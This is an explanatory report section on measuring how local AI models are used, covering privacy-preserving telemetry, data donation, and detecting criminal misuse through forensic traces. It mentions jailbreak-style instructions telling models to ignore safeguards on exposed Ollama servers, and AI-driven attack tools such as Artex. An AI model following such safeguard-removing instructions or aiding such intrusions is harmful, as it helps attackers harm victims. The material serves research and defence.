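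Smaller apps differ in how they handle usage data. AnythingLLM (2025) collects some from its mobile app unless the user turns this off. Osaurus, an app for Macs, shows new users a pre-ticked box for sharing usage data. Msty used to send a signal whenever someone opened the app, but has stopped and now advertises that it has no telemetry. Privacy helps sell local software, so its makers have a commercial reason to collect little data.

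Ollama, LM Studio, any-llm and vLLM could at best show how much people use local models. None of them reports what the requests are about.

### Counting topics without sending text

An app could sort requests on the user's machine. Suppose the joinery runs a model locally. When Petra finishes her letter, a small classifier on her computer assigns it to "business correspondence", one of 30 categories, and adds one to that category's counter. At the end of the day, the app sends the 30 counters to a collector and resets them to zero. The collector adds up the counters from all devices and publishes the totals.

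In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025), a team at Google warns that small on-device models limit the quality of the sorting and that the extra work can slow the device down. The app's maker also has to choose the categories in advance, as OpenAI did for its study of ChatGPT.

Counts can be sensitive too. A report of fourteen questions about illness in one day suggests a good deal about the sender, and the network address that comes with it may identify them. The collector can promise to discard the address, but the sender can't check whether it does.

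Mozilla's *Testing Privacy-Preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2018) describes a Firefox trial of one remedy, Prio, which splits each report between servers run by separate organisations. In simplified form, if Petra's count is 6, her computer might send 417 to one server and −411 to the other. Neither number alone reveals anything about her count. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all devices, and adding the two results gives the true total. This protects Petra as long as the two organisations don't compare individual reports.

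### Adding random errors on the device

Petra doesn't have to trust any server if her own computer makes its report unreliable. Suppose the question is whether someone used the device for legal documents this week. With randomised response, the device reports the true answer with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

and otherwise reports the opposite. A true report is $p/(1-p) = e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as a false one, so the method satisfies differential privacy with $\delta = 0$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the device reports the truth about 73% of the time, and a "yes" from Petra's computer is only weak evidence about Petra.

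The errors largely cancel out over many devices, because we know how often they occur. Let $\pi$ be the true share of devices with this use. The expected share of "yes" reports, $\lambda$, includes true ones from devices with the use and false ones from the rest:

$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\pi.$$

Putting in the observed share $\hat\lambda$ and solving for $\pi$ gives the corrected estimate:

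$$\hat\pi = \frac{\hat\lambda-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 devices really had used AI for legal documents. About 73 of them report "yes", and so do about 2,663 of the other 9,900, for a total of 2,736, or 27.36%. If none of the devices had used AI this way, we would expect 26.89%. The difference is about 0.46 percentage points, and dividing it by $2p-1$, which is 0.462, gives the true figure of 1%.

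In practice, the number of false reports varies by chance, and the correction magnifies this variation. With $n$ devices, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{2p-1}\sqrt{\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n}}.$$

| True share | Devices | Standard error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.96 percentage points |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.10 percentage points |
| 30% | 10,000 | 1.06 percentage points |
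| 30% | 1,000,000 | 0.11 percentage points |

With 10,000 devices, the error for the rare use is about as large as the use itself, so the estimate could easily be 2.5%, or even negative. A million devices are enough to measure it, while 10,000 are plenty for a use with a 30% share. Without the random errors, 10,000 devices would measure the rare use to within about 0.1 percentage points. Getting the same precision with the privacy protection requires roughly 94 times as many devices.

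Estimates become less precise as each device answers more questions. If each of the 10,000 devices answers 20 questions and the total $\varepsilon$ has to stay at 1, each answer gets an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, and the standard error rises to about 20 percentage points. Having each device answer one question chosen at random would be better. About 500 devices would then answer each question, and the standard error would be around four percentage points for a rare use.

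Repeated reports also weaken the protection. If Petra's true answer stays the same for a month and her computer adds fresh errors every day, the answer it reports more often is almost certainly the true one. The computer could store its first noisy answer and repeat it, but its reports would then not reflect any change in what Petra does.

In *Usage of Differential Privacy & RAPPOR* (Fritzsche, 2017), Mozilla proposed testing a method of this kind in Firefox. Until then, Mozilla had collected sensitive data, such as which sites people visited, only from users who opted in, and Fritzsche wanted to avoid the bias this caused. Mozilla planned to collect the home pages of a random group of users without asking them first, though they could opt out. In reply, David Bruant asked Mozilla to set a firm limit on how often a device would report the truth and to publish how many people opted out. Whether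 a company may collect data without asking remains an open question even when random errors limit what it can learn about each person.

If one trusted machine saw all the true answers and added noise only to the total, the noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ would typically change the count by one or two devices. Adding noise on each of 10,000 devices instead changes the count by about 96. This difference is a strong reason to look for a central machine that people can trust.

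### Google's sealed-off program

Google built such a system for Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech on the device. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that the developers wanted to know whether people recorded reminders, business meetings or something else. The system uses trusted execution environments, the isolated parts of a processor used in confidential computing. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) had announced the underlying technique seven months earlier in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*.

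In the talk *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon uses the example of a voice note about phoning an insurance office, which includes a client's name, address and policy number. The system handles it as follows:

1. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service that runs in an isolated environment. It checks that the service's software and the list of programs allowed to process the data both appear in a public log.
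2. The phone encrypts the transcript and uploads it with the list attached. Google's servers store the file but can't read it.
3. The key service releases the decryption key only to a program on the list, after checking cryptographic evidence that the program is running unaltered in an isolated environment.
4. There, a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, reads the transcript and labels it "reminder". The software processes each upload separately and resets the model afterwards.
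5. The program limits how much each upload can add to the counts, adds them up, adds noise, and releases only the totals for categories that are large enough. In Tandon's example, the analyst never hears about a recording of an alien encounter.

Google ran this on recordings from people who had switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone". It published an example chart of the results at $\varepsilon = 1$, with larger rectangles for more common topics. The chart doesn't show how many recordings were used or how often Gemma chose the wrong topic. According to Tandon, by June 2026 the system could process batches on the order of 100,000 inputs, but it still ran on ordinary processors, and speed and memory limits made it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters.

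Analysts can change the question without updating anyone's phone. Even a question designed to single out one person wouldn't expose them, because the program adds noise to the totals whatever the model answers. Cheu and colleagues also plan to add clustering like Urania's, which could find uses that nobody had listed.

Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats every upload as separate, although Lagzdin and Ramage describe the guarantee as protecting each user. To protect a week of someone's recordings, an app's developers have to schedule uploads carefully, for example by sending one combined upload a week. The system also depends on the chip's maker not colluding with Google. The length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes or its pattern of memory access could still reveal something about the contents.

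Cheu and colleagues also describe how a dishonest operator could use fake uploads to spy on a real one. The system limits how many categories one upload may count towards, and sets that limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of categories in each upload. Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to one harmless category or to that one and an embarrassing one. The operator adds 82 fake uploads with one category and 17 with two. When the system ranks all 100 by number of categories, Alice's number is the 83rd and becomes the limit, so a limit of two reveals that her upload belongs to the embarrassing category. The real system adds noise to this step as well, which prevents the attack.

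Google has since added a second layer of protection, because researchers keep finding leaks in this kind of hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes encryption that lets a server add up numbers without decrypting any of them. Small groups of phones hold pieces of the information needed to decrypt the total. If the hardware failed, individual reports would still be safe. Google plans to use this for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect people from unwanted content. But the protocol is built for adding up numbers, so the phone has to do the classifying itself, using a small model with all its limits.

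| Method | What leaves the device | Whom the user has to trust | Error from the privacy protection, for 10,000 devices at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain counts | Number of requests in each category | The collector | None |
| Random errors on the device | An answer that may be false | Only the software on the device | About 96 devices |
| Sealed-off program | Encrypted text | The chip's maker and the published software | One or two devices |

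The sealed-off program gives the most detail with the least error, but it needs the text itself. A lawyer who runs a model locally may not want to explain to a client why an encrypted copy of a file went to Google.

### How many people agree to report

All of these methods depend on people leaving the reporting switched on. Figures from other software vary enormously.

| Software | How it asked | Share reporting |
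|---|---|---|
| Firefox test versions, 2011 | Users had to opt in | Under 3% |
| Home Assistant, 2021 | New users saw the question during setup; existing users got no prompt | About 20% to 25%, estimated |
| Ubuntu 18.04, 2018 | The system asked at first login, with sharing already selected | 67% |

The Ubuntu figure comes from Ubuntu's *A first look at desktop metrics*. The default setting probably explains much of the result, because people who simply clicked through shared their data, according to It's FOSS's *Ubuntu Data Collection Report is Out! Read the Interesting Facts*. Ubuntu didn't disclose the sample size.

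Home Assistant is free software for controlling lights, heating and other household devices. Like local AI, it appeals to people who don't want to depend on a company's servers. Home Assistant's *100k analytics* (2021) estimated that the 100,000 installations that reported were a fifth to a quarter of the total. Home Assistant now lists 661,006 installations and estimates that less than a quarter of users opt in to reporting, which implies a total of more than 2.6 million. An older version of the statistics gives a sharing rate of 79%, but apparently only among installations that already reported something.

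A low opt-in rate doesn't always distort the results. Mozilla's *Comparing the Bias in Telemetry Data vs The Typical Firefox User* (2011) compared Firefox's start-up times for people who had opted in with those for everyone. Mozilla could compare them because almost every copy of Firefox already sent its start-up time through a separate feature. It analysed 1,000 random samples of about 20,000 records each and found no significant difference.

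This is reassuring about start-up times, which have little to do with whether people like to share data, but much less so about what people ask an AI model. To repeat Mozilla's test for topics, researchers would need to know what the people who refused to share data had asked about.

Firefox telemetry is now on by default, but users can turn it off, according to Mozilla's *Data Collection*. Even counting the people who turn it off can cause offence. To do this, Mozilla once distributed an add-on that sent a small report from 1% of users. *Mozilla is still screwing around with privacy in Firefox* objected that users could opt out of the report only by creating a hidden setting.

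### Conversations that people hand over

Some people go further and share whole conversations. Researchers can then use the text to study new questions years later, which they can't do with a counter.

WildChat is the biggest such collection described here. Its creators let people use ChatGPT through public websites if they agreed to have their chats collected and released. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, counted 3,176,122 conversations after cleaning. The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025 and include times and rough locations. These websites offered little to people who already had a good AI service, and anyone with confidential questions had good reason to avoid them.

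ShareChat contains 129,337 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025 that users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude made public through share links. Researchers later collected them from the web and from archives. People who share a link with friends or colleagues aren't knowingly giving the chat to researchers, so this isn't data donation in the strict sense. The collection leaves out everyone who never shared a link, and probably most of the conversations that sharers found dull or embarrassing.

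Zu warns that neither collection is a random sample of AI users and reports that the share of conversations about politics differed several-fold between platforms. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used both collections to study how often people question an AI's answers. When the AI had made a checkable claim, people asked for support or disagreed in 30.3% of replies in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. The ShareChat conversations were about twice as long. Different models may explain some of these differences, but people may also prefer to share conversations in which they caught the AI making a mistake.

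Both collections help make up for companies' secrecy about their logs, as does the AI Observatory, which pools several donated datasets. But the two collections consist of conversations with hosted services, so they contain nothing about what people do with models on their own machines.

Researchers could also ask local users to donate their chats. LM Studio, for example, saves chats on the user's disk, so a volunteer could hand them over without any company's help. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 553 donated transcripts from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, whose conversations outsiders can't normally see. Removing very short chats and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity left 145 transcripts from 92 people. That was enough to compare how the apps respond to users in distress, but not to estimate how many users are in distress.

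Users also can't consent on behalf of the other people they write about. Petra can agree to donate her letter, but the owner of the Hotel Svea hasn't agreed to let strangers read about the divorce.

### Refusal and false reports

We can correct for random errors because we know how often the device makes them, but we can't correct for refusal this way. Suppose 10,000 people run a model locally and 1,000 of them use it for something they'd rather hide. If 5% of those 1,000 and 25% of the others agree to report, the collector gets 50 reports with this use and 2,250 without it, and concludes that the share is 2.2% instead of 10%.

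In general, if $r_1$ is the reporting rate among people with the hidden use and $r_0$ is the rate among everyone else, the reports will show a share of

$$\frac{\pi r_1}{\pi r_1 + (1-\pi) r_0}.$$

To calculate the true share $\pi$, we would need the ratio of $r_1$ to $r_0$, and the reports contain no information about it. Better encryption might bring the two rates closer together by persuading some worried people to take part, but it won't persuade someone who is writing malware.

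Users can also easily refuse to report. A model's weights can't send anything, so any reporting has to come from the program that runs them, and the same weights work in many programs. Users can stop vLLM's reports by changing one setting. They can instead delete the reporting code, switch to Msty or disconnect the computer. As longform.social explains, telemetry has to pass through the user's own network, where a technically skilled person can inspect it. This lets people check a developer's promises about a local app, but it also lets them block reports.

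Others may send false reports. In a public discussion about adding telemetry to the Go programming language's tools, one participant asked what would stop people from sending garbage. Google's system lets phones check the server's software, but Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't keep out fabricated uploads. The noise still protects real people's privacy, but fake reports can distort the totals.

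Random errors added on the device make forgery more effective. Because many "yes" reports are expected to be false, the correction gives each one a weight of $p/(2p-1)$, or 1.58 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Suppose 100 fake devices that always answer "yes" join 10,000 real ones, 100 of which have the use being measured. Without random errors, the reported share would be 2.0%. With them, the corrected estimate would be about 2.6%. With stronger privacy, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each fake device would add more than ten to the estimated count.

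A collector could limit forgery by accepting reports only from registered devices or accounts. But registration would identify people who chose local software to stay anonymous, and it wouldn't stop the owner of a registered device from sending false answers.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

A law could require the makers of local AI software to build in reporting that users can't switch off. This would remove most of the bias caused by ordinary users refusing to report, because people who never change their settings would all be in the data, whatever they think about privacy.

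The people who most want to hide their use would still avoid reporting it. Much of this software is open source, so anyone could publish a copy without the reporting code, and the old versions would keep working. Sokhansanj's objections to monitoring personal computers would also apply to enforcement. The burden would fall mainly on people who obey the law, and the figures on misuse would hardly improve.

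Compulsory reporting would also remove some of the benefits of local models. An app that has to send reports needs at least an occasional connection, which the cassava farmers in East Africa may not have. A reporting channel that now sends only counts could send text after an update. In the discussion about Go, another participant doubted that even telemetry with an opt-out complied with the EU's data protection law. A new law could provide a legal basis for reporting, but legislators would have to justify collecting data from people's own machines.

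Software companies already require some reporting from business customers. HashiCorp's *Anonymous product usage reporting* describes a system that adds usage data to the reports customers make under their licences. Customers can opt out of sharing the usage data, but those who turn off automatic reports send manual ones instead. HashiCorp has a contract with these customers, but the publisher of a free model often doesn't know who has downloaded it.

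A narrower duty for large firms would be easier to defend. A statistics office could require them to report each year how many requests their private servers handled and roughly what kinds of work these involved. Each firm would compile the figures from its own logs, so nobody outside the firm would read a prompt and no reporting software would have to run on anyone's computer. Firms could still lie, but the office could audit a few of them. Small firms such as Petra's nine-person joinery would be exempt.

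## Can misuse be tracked by the traces it leaves?

Criminals have good reason to lie in surveys and switch off telemetry, but their attacks leave evidence that others can find. A victim's computer may hold a copy of the malware, and a security company may find the attacker's server open to the internet. Investigators can use this evidence without a model provider's help, which would matter a great deal if attackers ran models themselves.

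In June 2025, OpenAI published ten cases of misuse from the previous three months. In Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier thought such reports would be useful only briefly. He argued that the models hadn't been good enough for this kind of work a year earlier, and that "next year the threat actors will run their AI models locally", where companies couldn't see them.

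### Have attackers switched to local models?

Six months later, SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, similarly predicted in *LLMs & Ransomware* that the most skilled ransomware groups, which lock victims' files and demand payment, would run their own models by default. It reported growing interest in open models among criminals, but had less evidence that they were using them. PromptLock, its example of ransomware built around a language model, was an early proof of concept.

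Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that self-hosting was growing but still limited in practice, and that even people with openly criminal aims mostly preferred commercial models. Most of its evidence came from underground forums, where people complained that local models made too many things up. They put the cost of a good set-up at $5,000 to $50,000. One seller of hacking tools had concluded that a local model was "more of a burden than something productive".

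These complaints may already have been out of date. Some forum members were installing models from 2023, which were far weaker than the open-weight models of early 2026. Check Point Research also points out that the most capable attackers leave few traces in forums. SentinelLABS's prediction was about those attackers, so both findings could be right.

By autumn there was better evidence, largely because of Artex, a program that directs a language model through the steps of a break-in and works with almost any model, open or closed. A Chinese engineer published it in the summer of 2026 for testing defences, and criminals and state-backed groups soon adopted it. In November, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reported that Chinese models were the most common on the attacker-controlled Artex installations the FBI had examined. The most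 common of these were DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and cheap and had few visible safeguards.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar account in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine programs like Artex with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

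So attackers have moved towards open-weight models, but that doesn't show they run them locally. Artex can run on an attacker's machine while the model runs on a server elsewhere, as with Claude Code. DeepSeek and many hosting companies sell access to DeepSeek's models, and the resellers that the NCSC mentions also sell access to hosted models. Greig also describes an Amazon investigation into a campaign that used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, so at least some of that use went through a company's servers.

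Schneier correctly predicted that attackers would have alternatives to the companies that publish misuse reports, and his timing was about right. There is no good evidence that most attackers now run their own models. OpenAI can't see requests to DeepSeek's servers or to a model on an attacker's laptop, so it hardly matters to OpenAI which of these attackers use. It does matter to the police, because they can ask a hosting company for its records.

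Companies are also still reporting misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI both published new cases in autumn 2026, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers going to considerable trouble in spring 2026 to get anonymous access to premium commercial models.

### Evidence that doesn't come from a provider

SentinelLABS says security researchers know very little about how attackers use language models. Most of what they know comes from providers, though victims occasionally find traces of a model. Some other sources become available late, and many can't show whether AI was involved.

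| Source | What it reveals | When it arrives | Can it show AI involvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of a break-in | What the attacker reached and took | Often weeks or months later, if the victim notices | Sometimes |
| Recovered malware | What the program can do | When someone finds a copy | Yes, if the program contacts a model; otherwise analysts have to judge |
| Underground forums | What people want, try and complain about | Within days | Only if the posts are true |
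| Internet scans | Model servers and attack consoles left open | Within days or weeks | Yes, but not whether anyone misuses them |
| Decoy servers | Attempts to break into the decoys | Almost at once | Sometimes |
| Victim reports | Money or data lost | After the harm | Rarely |
| Hotlines for abusive imagery | Images that people have shared | After someone reports them | Often, but less reliably as image generators improve |
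| An attacker's own files | Plans, prompts and failures | After a leak or a seizure | Usually |

### VoidLink and the difficulty of recognising AI's work

In January 2026, Check Point Research revealed VoidLink, malware for controlling Linux servers. It had more than 30 add-on modules and was so well made that analysts first thought a team had spent several months building it. Then they obtained planning documents that the author had exposed by mistake.

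The documents showed that one person had built VoidLink with an AI coding tool. The developer set the goals and reviewed the results, while the AI wrote a detailed plan and then the program. Check Point Research estimates that the work would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks. The AI produced a working version in about a week, and the code reached more than 88,000 lines. The code matched the plans so closely that there was little doubt where it came from. Without the developer's mistake, VoidLink would probably still be attributed to a human team.

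VoidLink's author used TRAE SOLO, a commercial product from the Chinese company ByteDance, rather than running a model locally, so a provider may well have had a record of the requests. Outsiders still learned that AI was involved only from the author's mistake.

Check Point Research now advises analysts to assume from the start that AI may have helped write any malware they find. This is sensible for defenders, who don't want to underestimate what one person can do. But a researcher who used this assumption to count AI-assisted malware would end up including all malware in the count.

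Code sometimes shows signs that AI helped write it. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an attack program that could get past two-factor login on a widely used administration tool. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, so the group had "high confidence" that AI had helped. The group didn't think the model was Gemini, but such clues couldn't show where the model had run. They also depend on how today's models write code, which may change.

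Malware that uses a model while it runs is easier to recognise. Google's analysts found a prompt and the name of a Gemini model inside PromptSpy, malware that takes control of Android phones. Because PromptSpy sent its requests to Google, the company could disable the accounts and other resources behind it. If similar malware used a model on the attacker's own server, analysts could still find the prompt, but no provider could cut off access.

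### Break-ins, decoys and false alarms

Victims' own records can be detailed. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* uses Amazon's cloud logs to reconstruct a 16-day intrusion that involved four accounts. At one point the attacker made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. No person can type that fast, but an ordinary script can, so speed alone doesn't prove that a language model was in charge. Elastic attributes the intrusion to CyberStrikeAI, an AI attack tool. Cloud logs show what the tool did to the victim, but they don't record the conversation between the tool and its model.

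People can also suspect AI where there was none. The FBI published its Artex alert on November 13, just as Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks were having problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) explains that officials hadn't linked any of these disruptions to Artex, and that several turned out to have technical causes. A tally based on news reports and suspicion could easily have included them.

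Decoy servers avoid some of these problems. Amazon runs a network of them called MadPot, which looks to attackers like ordinary machines. According to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, the decoys recorded attackers using Artex to hunt for keys in AI applications. Decoys can record attacks without anyone first suffering a loss or noticing a break-in, including attempts that would have failed against a real target, which victims seldom report. But they mostly catch attackers who search widely, and may miss someone who spends a month on one chosen hospital.

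### What internet scans count

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing a setting. *Silent Brothers* reports that researchers from SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps the internet, scanned for computers opened this way for 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings.

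A scan found 201 machines, about one in 870, using standard instructions that tell a model to ignore its safeguards. The true number is probably higher, because the scan could read these instructions only on machines that revealed them. The number also doesn't show how many users are criminals, since many people remove safeguards to write horror stories or erotic fiction, and an attacker may leave them in place. The scan showed which models were installed, but not what anyone asked them. The researchers couldn't tell what type of network almost a fifth of the machines were on.

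The open machines are also a small and unusual group. Ollama later reported 8.9 million monthly users, and the 175,108 open machines equal only about 2% of that number. Most people who run Ollama never appear in a scan, and someone with something to hide has more reason than most to keep a server closed. Trends are hard to interpret too. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the number of AI tools open to the internet grew by more than 60% in nine months, which could mean that more people were running such tools or that more of them were careless.

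Scans for Artex come closer to measuring misuse, since the program is built for breaking into systems. The published counts differ widely:

| Source | Period | Exposed Artex consoles |
|---|---|---|
| Lake (2026), in *ARTEX* | Published November 5, 2026 | 1,465 |
| JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the FBI alert | Early November 2026 | Over 1,600 |
| ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) | June 1 to November 24, 2026 | 8,427 |

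The last figure includes every console seen in almost six months, even those that had since disappeared, which probably explains much of the difference. About 90% of these consoles first appeared after October 8, when Artex was no longer available from its original page. Taking the program down didn't stop it from spreading, because other people had already published copies.

None of these figures is a count of attackers. The totals include consoles that belong to researchers and professional security testers, and the FBI thinks they miss many others hidden behind firewalls. A console is only the program that sends commands, so counting consoles doesn't show how many models run locally.

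### Victims and hotlines

Victims can often say what they lost. According to the FBI alert, attackers using Artex took the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack hit customers of a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, and was followed by attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 connected customer systems.

But linking losses like these to a particular tool takes an investigation, which small frauds rarely get. If Petra Holm's joinery paid a forged invoice, she could tell the police how much money was gone and show them the email, but she wouldn't know whether a person or a model had written it. Official warnings don't provide a total either. ThreatRoundup notes that the FBI's notice of December 5 gave no number of incidents, although attacks had been under way worldwide since at least October.

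Hotlines such as Britain's Internet Watch Foundation take reports of child sexual abuse imagery and work to get it removed. An illegal image is evidence of a crime whether or not anyone knows who made it. Analysts can often recognise a synthetic image, though this gets harder as image generators improve. Hotlines are especially important because the generators that offenders mostly use can run without a provider. But a hotline learns about an image only after someone shares it and someone else reports it. Images that an offender makes but doesn't share usually stay unknown until the police seize the device.

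### Are AI-assisted attacks becoming more common?

Several sources agree that attacks are increasing. The NCSC reported a marked rise on November 24, after organisations in several sectors described incidents. A day earlier, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks over about three weeks. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, but their account fits the NCSC's.

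Some of the increase could still come from better recognition. The number of recorded AI-assisted break-ins is

$$R = Bda,$$

where $B$ is the true number, $d$ is the share that victims discover, and $a$ is the share of discovered cases in which investigators recognise AI.

Suppose there are 1,000 such break-ins a year. Victims discover 40% of them and investigators recognise AI in 10% of those, which gives 40 recorded cases. If investigators learn what to look for and recognise AI in 30% the next year, the number of recorded cases triples to 120 even though nothing else has changed. The FBI and several security companies published descriptions of Artex's traces during the autumn, so $a$ has probably gone up.

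This is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Thousands of new Artex consoles appeared after October 8, and counting them didn't require anyone to recognise AI in a break-in.

Errors in the other direction may become more important. The NCSC says today's attack programs are "noisy", so they are easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be quieter. If break-ins doubled to 2,000 but victims discovered only 10% of them, the recorded cases would fall from 120 to 60, assuming investigators still recognised AI in 30% of the discovered break-ins. Recorded misuse would then fall while actual misuse grew, as it would in provider logs when attackers leave.

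Traces also arrive late. Attackers were using Artex by August, but the FBI didn't issue its first alert until mid-November. On November 3, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), experts hadn't observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements are about different things, but they suggest that officials can take a couple of months to describe a trend. In the 2025 espionage case, by contrast, Anthropic was banning accounts within days of detecting the operation.

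### Harm leaves more evidence than preparation

Most of the attackers in Anthropic's study of banned accounts had used Claude to prepare attacks, not to move around inside a victim's network. If they had used local models, investigators might eventually have found the break-ins and some of the malware, but would probably have missed most of the unfinished tools and the people who gave up.

Published material also gives an incomplete picture of influence operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw people in Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use AI to produce political satire and other propaganda. It also saw requests for help with writing articles and code, but hadn't found the resulting material in public. A researcher looking only at published posts would have missed these attempts. Even a public post may not show whether AI wrote it or what its author hoped to achieve.

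It is hard to infer intent from an attack's effects. A server's owner may be unable to tell a thief's failed break-in from a professional security test. AI providers often can't tell from their logs either, but the logs at least contain what the user typed before and after the attempt.

An attacker's own files can fill many of these gaps. The security firm OALABS received a copy of the working folder of the hacker in Uren's case who met few refusals, and it showed how vague many of the requests had been. The hacker had also edited a CV on the same server, which revealed who they were. McCarthy and Ramati likewise used an operator's leaked logs to reconstruct one attack from both sides.

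Wherever the model ran, files like these can reveal failed attempts and plans that no victim would see. A local model's conversations may be on the attacker's disk too. But researchers get such files only when an attacker makes a mistake or someone seizes or leaks them, and attackers who make mistakes may not be typical. The police also need to suspect someone before they can search a computer, so they would usually find evidence of preparation only after tracing an attack to that person.
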